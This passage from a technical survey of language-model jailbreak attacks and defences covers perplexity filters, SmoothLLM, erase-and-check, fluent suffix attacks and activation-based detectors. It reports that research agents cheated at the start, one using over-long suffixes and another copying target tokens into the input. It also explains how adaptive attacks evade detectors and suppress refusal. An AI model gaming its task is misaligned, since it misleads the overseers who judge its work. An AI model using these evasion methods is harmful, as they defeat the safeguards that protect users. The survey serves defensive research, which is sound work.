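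The agents mostly merged pieces of published attacks and adjusted the settings. Their more original ideas were ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as replacing a few tokens at random after a long period without progress. They needed the library of earlier work to do well. When Opus 4.6 started from GCG alone, even with internet access, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library.

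The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds, and starting each search from the best previous answer. These changes improved its training score but did not help on the hidden targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that the input had room for the ten target tokens themselves, so it could copy them in. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. Anyone who uses agents in this way needs hidden tests and someone to read the code.

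*Claudini* ends by arguing that a new defence should at least survive attacks of this kind. This seems right as a minimum, and it strengthens the old warning against testing a defence only with existing attacks at their default settings. Papers that propose new attacks also need to tune the older methods they compare against. Tuning alone cut the loss of the strongest older method by more than a third, so a new attack can look better than it is when compared with an untuned one.

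Passing such a test would still leave much about a defence untested, because the agents needed the target's weights and only improved the search for a target text that people had chosen. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the researchers picked a target that makes the model skip its reasoning and declare the message safe. Geisler and colleagues' result on circuit breakers shows how much can depend on that choice. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that each defence needs an attack worked out by hand, and *Claudini* automates only part of that work.

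## Perplexity filters, and attacks constrained to read as fluent text

GCG picks tokens only for their effect on the model's reply, so its suffixes usually look like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Within three months of GCG's release in July 2023, four research groups had published defences that exploit this. Some measured how unlikely a prompt's text was. Others altered or deleted parts of the prompt to disrupt the suffix while preserving the request.

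### Perplexity as a detector

The perplexity of a text $x$ with $t$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it.

Perplexity is an average, so a long fluent passage can hide a short odd one. For example, if 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10 are followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of $10^{0.8} \times 10{,}000^{0.2} = 10^{1.6}$, or about 40, which would not stand out. A filter that scores ten tokens at a time would find windows with a perplexity of around 10,000. Many filters therefore score short windows as well as the whole prompt.

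Jain and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so that none of those requests alone would trigger the filter. On five small open models, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the plain filter missed 1% of them on one model. But on ordinary instructions from another benchmark, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. When Guanaco computed the perplexities, the windowed filter flagged 16%. AdvBench consists of tidy English sentences, and real requests vary much more.

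A single typo can cause a false alarm in a perplexity filter. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Doubling the final "d" raises it to 1,045, while changing "good" to "bad" raises it only to 237.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, avoided many of these errors by considering a prompt's length as well as its perplexity. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 harmless ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, and others contained code, mathematics or languages other than English. GCG prompts are always fairly long, because they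 consist of a full request plus a suffix, so a small classifier was trained on both measures. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test data, and its reported scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts came from uniform datasets, so the false alarm rate for real users could be much higher. The classifier also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

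The choice of model used to compute perplexity also matters. According to *LatentBreak* (2025), some models are worse than others at detecting a local rise in perplexity. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that scores from different language models are not comparable, and proposes computing perplexity from the frequencies of short token sequences instead.

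An attacker who knows about the filter can make low perplexity part of the goal. Jain and colleagues gave GCG the combined loss $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{target}} + \alpha L_{\text{ppl}}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacks worked little better than the bare requests, and although they almost always passed the plain filter, only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the success rate to 52% and the share passing the windowed filter to 32%. Jain and colleagues attributed the attacks' limited success to the weakness of existing text optimisers and left open whether better ones would appear.

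### Voting over damaged copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that GCG suffixes are brittle. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of each prompt and randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere, since the defender does not know whether the prompt has a suffix or where it is. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The defence then returns an answer chosen at random from those with the majority label.

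If each copy independently blocks the attack with probability $b$, the vote blocks it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, b^{t}(1-b)^{N-t}.$$

With five copies and $b = 0.8$, the vote blocks the attack about 94% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so it can also hurt. If $b$ is 0.4, the vote blocks the attack only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for one damaged copy.

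Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least $k$ of its characters change and works otherwise. They can then calculate $b$ from $k$, $q$ and the lengths of the prompt and suffix. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which about 96 belonged to the suffix. Setting $q$ to 5% alters eight characters across such a prompt. A single copy then blocks the attack about 99% of the time if $k$ is 2, about 51% if $k$ is 5, and about 1% if $k$ is 8. When $k$ is 5, a vote over ten copies raises the rate only to about 66%.

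The guarantee therefore covers only suffixes that behave as assumed and have a known $k$. A defender cannot know $k$ for an attack that does not exist yet, and an attacker can search for a suffix with a high $k$.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG cannot compute gradients through random character changes, so they attacked a differentiable imitation of SmoothLLM and transferred the resulting suffixes to the real defence. These suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is only weak evidence of security, because the attack may have failed due to a poor imitation, and earlier image defences that relied on obfuscated gradients failed.

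### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) offer a guarantee that needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ deletions. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions as harmful.

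Suppose $d$ is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the versions will be missing exactly those 15 tokens, so the filter will check the original request alone. If it flags that request, the attack fails, whichever 15 tokens the attacker chose. In general, if the filter flags $P$, erase-and-check flags $P \oplus s$ for every suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens.

The guaranteed detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which Kumar and colleagues could measure without running an attack. When they prompted Llama 2 to act as the filter, it flagged 92% of AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained on 400 AdvBench requests, flagged all of the remaining 120. Those 120 closely resemble its training data, so that result is weak evidence that it would detect other kinds of harmful request.

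The same logic covers additions in the middle of a prompt, but the defence has to check many more versions. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the defender has to try deleting every possible combination. For a 40-token prompt and up to six added tokens, that is about 4.6 million versions. Even on Kumar and colleagues' test prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, against 0.3 seconds for a single inserted block of up to 30 tokens.

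The guarantee does not cover additions longer than $d$ or requests that the filter misses even without an addition. It also does not cover changes to the request itself, such as rewording, because deletions cannot restore the original.

Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt. When Kumar and colleagues erased up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. They also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds each, but it gives no guarantee.

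### Searching for fluent attacks

Attackers soon found better ways to make attacks both fluent and successful than adding a penalty to GCG. Two attacks from 2023 share the name AutoDAN. The one by Liu and colleagues is a genetic search that starts from jailbreak prompts written by people. It recombines sentences from these prompts, replaces words, and keeps the versions that make the model most likely to begin its reply with a target phrase. The results are usually readable because the search starts from readable prompts.

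Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN writes an adversarial suffix from left to right. It chooses each token using a weighted sum of how much the token raises the probability of the target opening and how likely it is to follow the text so far. In GCG, swapping a token in the middle of a suffix can make the text on both sides less fluent. Writing from left to right avoids this because each token only has to fit what comes before it.

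COLD-Attack (2024) returned to continuous optimisation. It represents each position in the text as a list of scores for all possible tokens, which the attacker can change gradually. An "energy" function adds up penalties for failing to elicit the target reply, for lack of fluency, and for breaking any other rule the attacker sets, such as a required tone. The attacker uses the function's gradient, with some random noise, to reduce the total penalty, then turns the scores into text.

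AdvPrompter (2024) trains a language model to write readable suffixes. The training alternates between searching for suffixes that work on the target model and training the first model to produce them. The trained model can then write a suffix for a new request in seconds, without another search.

All four methods balance fluency against the probability of a harmful reply. Like GCG, they usually target a reply with particular wording.

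### The Semantic Representation Attack

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, count any reply with the intended meaning as a success. For a request $q$ and an addition $x$, they maximise the total probability of all such replies:

$$\max_x \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid q \oplus x),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of replies that share the harmful meaning. Geisler and colleagues' attack, which rewards any harmful reply, has a similar aim. The new attack also requires a perplexity below a threshold $\tau$.

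The attacker builds the addition one token at a time, considering only tokens to which the target model gives a probability above $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 20$, fewer than 20 of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary can qualify at each step, because the probabilities sum to 1. The rule also guarantees fluency, since a text whose tokens all have a probability above 1/20 must have a perplexity below 20. After each extension, a judge model checks whether the target now gives a reply with the harmful meaning, and the search stops when it does.

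Lian and colleagues justify this approach with what they call a coherence-convergence theorem. Under this theorem, if a request, an addition and one harmful reply together have a perplexity below $\tau$, any other reply with the same meaning has a probability greater than $\delta/(D+\epsilon)$, where $\delta$ is a minimum probability for the target replies, $D$ is the distance between the two replies as token sequences, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A prompt that leads fluently to one harmful reply should therefore also give some probability to replies that put the same content in similar words.

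This result is weaker than it may seem, because the condition concerns average perplexity, which can be low even when one crucial token is very unlikely. For example, in a 200-token text, 199 tokens might have a perplexity of 5, while the first word of the harmful reply has a probability of one in a million because the model nearly always refuses. The perplexity of the whole text would be about 5.3, which easily meets the theorem's condition, yet the model would almost never give this reply.

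The guaranteed probability can also be tiny. In the search, $\delta$ corresponds to $1/\tau^{M}$ for a reply of $M$ tokens. With $\tau = 20$ and a 20-token reply, this is about $10^{-26}$. Two replies with the same meaning can also have very different tokens, for example if they are in different languages, and a large $D$ lowers the bound further. The theorem therefore cannot show that an attack will succeed in practice, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

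In these experiments, the attack succeeded on an average of 89.4% of HarmBench requests across 18 open models, and on 100% for 11 of them. The next best attack, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, averaged 71.6%. However, many of the models had little resistance even to plain requests, which succeeded 43% of the time on average and 84.5% of the time on Zephyr 7B. On the three most resistant models, the new attack succeeded between 30% and 45% of the time, and an older attack did better on two of them. On Llama 2 7B, for example, GCG reached 46%, compared with 30% for the new attack. The search stops as soon as a HarmBench judge model labels a reply harmful, and HarmBench's usual scoring relies on the same judge, so the judge's false positives would count as successes.

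The evidence on fluency is stronger. Lian and colleagues gave each attack 60 seconds per AdvBench request and measured its success with and without a perplexity filter. The table shows the results for Vicuna 7B. BEAST is a 2024 attack that builds suffixes by sampling tokens the target model considers likely.

| Attack | Average perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
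| Plain request | 27 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GCG | 6,573 | 73.7% | 0.0% |
| BEAST | 157 | 93.7% | 44.0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 62 | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Semantic Representation Attack | 19 | 97.5% | 96.7% |

The Semantic Representation Attack's prompts had a lower perplexity than the plain requests, so any threshold that blocked most of them would also block many ordinary prompts. Its prompts became more natural as the search ran longer, whereas GCG's became stranger.

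The method needs the target's token probabilities, so against many closed models an attacker has to rely on transfer. Additions found on Vicuna 7B in 15 seconds worked on 84% of requests to Vicuna 13B, though the two models are closely related. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute model even when the target is open. Llama 2 gives nearly all its probability to a few continuations, which leaves the search few options, so they search on Vicuna and use the results against Llama 2. They also add several tokens at a time. The extended attack averaged 99.7% success across 26 open models. The evaluation used a different system for judging replies, so the improvement over 89.4% may not come entirely from the attack.

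### What the older defences still stop

Fluent attacks get past perplexity filters because their text is statistically similar to ordinary writing. They also weaken SmoothLLM, because a language model can still understand a persuasive paragraph with a few typos, whereas a GCG suffix may stop working when a few characters change. Most of SmoothLLM's altered copies of the prompt may then produce a harmful answer, and the majority vote will favour the attacker.

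In Robey and colleagues' own tests on four models, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM each cut GCG's average success rate from 24% to below 1%. Both defences were less effective against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request based on the target's replies. PAIR's average success rate fell from 53% to 36% with the filter and to 21% with SmoothLLM. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 82% of requests without a defence, 81% with the filter and 47% with SmoothLLM.

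*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar results from Google's tests of prompt injections hidden in emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against one that wrote readable text. The paper also warns of false alarms on emails that contain links, code or mathematics, and such emails are common.

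Some attacks whose text is neither gibberish nor fluent also get past perplexity filters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), BEAST raised the text's maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples and its average perplexity in 9. Perplexity varied so much among harmless texts that any threshold would have led to many errors. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes short suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of normal instructions, so a filter tuned to catch GCG misses them. It suggests scoring only the suffix, but a defender would first need to know where the suffix begins.

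SmoothLLM affects every user, because the model has to answer several damaged copies of each prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters replaced, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 64.3%. Replacing a block of consecutive characters instead gave 70.3%. To reduce this loss, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most such defences need a second language model to rewrite prompts or judge replies, which adds computation and gives attackers another target.

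Jain and colleagues had already tested paraphrasing as a defence. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before it reached Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without an adversarial suffix. But the quality of Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions also fell by about 10%. They then used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. An attacker with white-box access to the paraphraser could therefore get an adversarial suffix through it.

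A perplexity filter is still useful for catching crude attacks with little compute, as long as it does not automatically reject every prompt with a high score. Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts to other defences, or using the scores to help identify malicious users. A person who pastes in code or makes a typo would then still get an answer, perhaps after a short delay.

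## Defences built on a model's internal activations

People can word the same harmful request in endless ways, so a filter that looks only at wording will always miss some. Many researchers have turned to activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A model has to process a request's meaning before it can answer, so different wordings of one request may produce similar activations. A defender could then look for the shared pattern, or train the model to respond to it, without foreseeing every wording.

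Inside a language model, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads these lists and adds to their values. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to predict the next token. Each list can also be treated as the coordinates of a point, so researchers can check whether harmful and harmless requests produce points in different regions.

### The refusal direction

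Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that they do, and that the difference controls whether a model refuses. For each of 13 open chat models, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

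They computed this difference at every layer, for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and kept the version that best controlled refusals. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the product $\hat r^{\top} h$ measures how far an activation $h$ points in the refusal direction. Subtracting that component gives

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if an activation had only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and the refusal direction were $(1, 0)$, removing that direction would give $(0, 4)$. The part of the activation unrelated to refusal stays the same.

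When Arditi and colleagues removed the component of the models' activations along a single direction, at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on most tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Adding the direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, where the response was that yoga could be dangerous.

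This also suggests how adversarial suffixes work. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests produced activations that pointed strongly in the refusal direction, even with a random suffix attached. With an adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests, because parts of the model that normally attend to the request attended to the suffix instead. But Arditi and colleagues studied this effect with only one suffix on one model, and they caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

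*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the sign of harmfulness in place. A defender may therefore still be able to detect a harmful request from the activations when a jailbreak suppresses only refusal.

Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to a missing ability. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a single direction can be enough to control refusal even if it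 does not fully describe it.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to break down when they start producing harmful content. They reasoned that a defender can collect examples of harmful replies but cannot list every input that might lead to one.

The training compares a frozen copy of the model with the copy being trained. On harmful text, it minimises a rerouting loss,

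$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{frozen}}, h_{\text{new}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss therefore pushes the new activations away from the old ones until the two are at right angles. On ordinary conversations, a retain loss, $\lVert h_{\text{frozen}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$, keeps the activations close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses. Many of the harmful examples contain only a reply, without the request, so that the model learns to respond to its own output.

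In the original tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary conversation. On Mistral 7B, Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with adversarial training against GCG. The adversarially trained model resisted GCG slightly better (7.8% success versus 11.2% with circuit breakers), but PAIR succeeded on it far more often (59.9% versus 23.3%). This supports the idea that training on activations protects against a wider range of attacks.

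Stronger attacks, such as Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG, then did much better. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked the input embeddings directly and succeeded on 100% of requests to both Llama 3 and Mistral, compared with 9.6% and 15.7% respectively for the original embedding attack. Nobody can type such an attack, so the 100% figure does not measure how the models would fare against ordinary users, but it shows that they could still produce harmful replies. Nasr and colleagues later included circuit breakers in a retest that used text attacks.

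### Latent adversarial training

For language models, the inner step of adversarial training is usually a slow search over tokens. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations instead. Suppose $f$ is the part of the model that computes the activations for a prompt $x$, and $g$ is the part that turns them into a reply. The attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes a harmful reply $\tilde y$ as likely as possible:

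$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

Here $L$ is the negative log-probability of the reply. With the change $\delta^*$ in place, the trainer adjusts the weights to minimise $L(g(f(x)+\delta^*), y)$, which makes a refusal $y$ more likely. In the jailbreak experiments, each training step also made the opposite reply less likely, and the training data included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

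This takes much less computation because activations are continuous. One step of projected gradient descent can adjust all the numbers in $\delta$ at once, whereas a GCG step changes only one token. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses just 16 steps when it reimplements the method. Sheshadri and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the model. Adversarial training with GCG needed 6,558 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while their method needed nine times as many. The gap was smaller in computing time, with GCG training using about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method.

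On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the new method cut it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training but fell to 3.3% with the new method. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. These results do not isolate the effect of changing activations in the middle of the model, because the same training run also attacked the input embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

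The changes made to activations in training may not match those that real attacks cause. Some may be impossible to produce with any text, and some texts may shift the activations by more than $\epsilon$. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) tries to make the changes more realistic by removing features associated with refusal, as jailbreaks often do, and training the model to refuse anyway.

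### JBShield and the attack that broke it

A detector can also use a model's activations without changing the model's weights. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a "toxic" direction, which is the main difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction, which is the main difference between activations for jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. When the researchers translated these directions into words, the toxic one often gave words like "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak one gave words like "sure" and "yes".

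For a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average harmless activation from the prompt's activation and measures how closely the result aligns with the toxic direction. It computes a jailbreak score in the same way, starting from the average harmful activation. It flags the prompt only if

$$s_{\text{toxic}} \ge T_{\text{toxic}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{jailbreak}} \ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}.$$

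JBShield flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if the model's activations score high for both toxicity and jailbreaking. It requires both because the model should refuse a plain harmful request on its own, and a harmless role-play might resemble a jailbreak but should have a low toxic score. When JBShield flags a prompt, it strengthens the toxic direction in the activations and weakens the jailbreak direction.

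Across nine attacks and five open models, the detector was right 95% of the time on an equal mix of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The full defence cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. However, the detector needed 30 examples of each kind of attack, and it sometimes flagged harmless prompts because they were written in the style of a jailbreak. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in 850 role-play jailbreaks with harmless content, the detector wrongly flagged 23 of them on Llama 2 7B and 692 on Mistral 7B.

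Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. None succeeded more than 18% of the time on any model, and none succeeded at all on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, had much more success on Llama 3 8B with an attack that used full knowledge of the detector. Suffixes designed only to suppress refusal got past JBShield 6.1% of the time. When the search also took the detector into account, it produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) led to a harmful reply without triggering the detector. 30.7% of the suffixes still worked against JBShield's changes to the activations.

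JBShield detects a jailbreak only when both scores are high, on the assumption that a successful jailbreak raises both. In this test, all 88 suffixes had a high jailbreak score but none had a high toxic score. An attacker only has to lower one of the scores, and each depends on a single layer and the last token. After the detector was recalibrated with between 10 and 50 examples of each type, the attack still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had shown that ordinary jailbreaks still look harmful in the model's activations, but an attacker who searches for a jailbreak that doesn't look harmful may find one.

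### Rebuilding the detector

Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack left an unusual pattern across layers. At layer 18, the activations fell between those of harmless and harmful prompts, but by layer 32 they had moved back towards the harmful ones. Their new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, $z$, which RTV compares with typical values using the Mahalanobis distance:

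$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and which ones tend to vary together, so a small deviation can count as large if it is rare in that group. RTV computes a prompt's distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plain harmful ones, and flags any prompt that is far from both. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, and it leaves the model to refuse plain harmful requests.

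The table shows results on Llama 3 8B, with RTV's threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Requests encoded in Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

The comparison is rough. JBShield's figures for the first five attacks match the accuracies in its original paper, which also count harmless prompts. The last row favours RTV because the search optimised those prompts against JBShield, not RTV. RTV caught 81% of these prompts with false alarms limited to 1%.

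Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that an attacker cannot easily suppress refusal and imitate harmless prompts at the same time. This explanation is hard to accept because harmless prompts do not cause refusals, so the two goals should mostly coincide.

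In the attack's published formula, the term meant to draw a prompt towards the harmless group shrinks as the prompt moves away, so minimising it would push the prompt further from that group. This may be a misprint. If the code has the same error, it weakened the attack, and 7% could be far too low.

HiddenDetect, a similar detector, also combines refusal signals from several layers, but checking several layers is not enough on its own. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports tests in which an adaptive attack both evaded HiddenDetect and produced harmful output 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna.

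### Suppressing refusal without getting an answer

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tested whether a suffix could have the same effect as removing the refusal direction from the activations. They searched for suffixes that reduced the refusal component in Llama 2 7B, either at one layer and token or throughout the model. They scored the replies by checking for stock refusal phrases and by using HarmBench's judge.

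| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and token | 84% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and tokens | 91% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed directly | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is spread across the model, because the broadest search removed the most refusal phrases. But the narrower search produced harmful replies slightly more often, and both produced few, so the experiment does not show where refusal is located.

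The gap between the two columns is more informative. Removing the direction from the activations often led the model to answer, while the suffixes mostly changed the wording of replies that were still harmless. Text may be a poor way to control activations, at least when the search runs for only 200 steps. Suffixes worked better in Derya and Sunar's attack, although on a different model.

### Activation Consistency Training

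Consistency training teaches a model to treat an altered prompt like the original. For a jailbreak, the original is a plain harmful request that the model refuses, and the altered version is reworded to get an answer. For a prompt injection, the original is a task with clean data, and the altered version hides an instruction in the data. The same method can therefore teach a model to refuse a jailbreak and to carry on with its task despite an injection.

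The usual form of consistency training records the model's output for the original prompt and trains the model to give the same output for an altered one. Irpan and colleagues introduced a version for activations in 2025 and found the two about equally effective, with the output version slightly stronger against jailbreaks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) then compared them on five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

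Activation Consistency Training, or ACT, minimises

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_{\theta}(p_{\text{altered}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{original}})[\ell,t] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training, $\theta$ for the weights during training, $\ell$ for a layer and $t$ for a token position. The sum covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. There are typically about six, and they mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The output version has to train on the whole chain of thought and answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. Both versions also train on ordinary prompts to limit the damage to normal performance.

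Shah and colleagues tested both defences with fixed attacks and with an attacker policy trained separately against each defended model. The trained attackers nearly always succeeded against undefended models. Against jailbreak attackers, ACT cut the success rate to near zero on three of the five models, and the output version was less reliable overall.

The injection results were more mixed. On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output version and 29.6% against ACT. But when a trained attacker had eight attempts at each task, at least one worked on 57.4% of tasks with the output version and on 37.0% with ACT. A test with only fixed attacks would therefore have favoured the defence that was weaker against the trained attacker. On Phi-4-reasoning, the output version resisted the trained attacker better but did worse at ordinary tasks, and on Gemma-4-E4B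 neither defence was effective. ACT also tended to lower general performance by a few points.

Shah and colleagues investigated why ACT works by inserting a chain of thought in which the undefended model had already decided to help with a harmful request. Models trained with ACT still refused, while models trained on outputs often followed the inserted reasoning. This suggests that, in models trained with ACT, refusal is determined before the chain of thought begins.

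They also found another refusal direction by averaging the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations. Adding it to the untrained Qwen3-8B made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended version largely undid the defence. At the highest strength they tried, adding it also made the model refuse about 21% of harmless prompts. A defence that depends so heavily on one direction might be easy to attack with access to gradients, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

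### Whether activations are harder to fool

An attacker with a model's weights can compute how changing the input would affect the activations, just as GCG does for the output. If a detector's score varies smoothly with the activations, the attacker can include that score in the search. Measuring more activations does not necessarily prevent this. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who fooled detectors that measured thousands of activations at once, although they did so by changing embeddings.

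Finding text that has the same effect is harder, because one string of tokens has to both produce a harmful reply and keep the detector's score low. The experiments with suffixes suggest that this extra requirement can make attacks slower or less successful, but they do not show that it makes attacks impossible. An attacker with plenty of computing power could run 13 times as many search steps without much difficulty.

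The developer of a closed model has an important advantage because outsiders lack white-box access. Some developers already use simple activation detectors, called linear probes, in deployed systems. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a monitor with a secret key, so that an attacker who knows the method still cannot calculate the monitor's score. But the paper does not consider attackers who can query the monitor. A service that blocks every prompt its monitor flags gives the attacker some feedback with each block.

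Many attacks may not need any information about the detector. PAIR is not designed to hide a request's activations, yet RTV missed 42% of PAIR's jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar found that these prompts produce activations much like those of harmless prompts, and suggest that a defender may also need to analyse what a prompt means.

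## SECA: attacks that must keep a question's meaning

A fluent attack may ask for something quite different from the original request. This does not matter in a jailbreak, because the attacker only wants the forbidden reply. Some researchers instead start from harmless questions and allow only rewordings that keep the meaning. If such a rewording makes a model give a false answer, ordinary users can run into the same failure by chance. For example, a nurse who asks about a drug in slightly unusual words could get a wrong answer.

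These attacks require semantic equivalence, which is stricter than similarity. For example, "What is 15% of 80?" and "What is 15% of 90?" look almost the same but have different answers.

### Synonym swaps that changed the meaning

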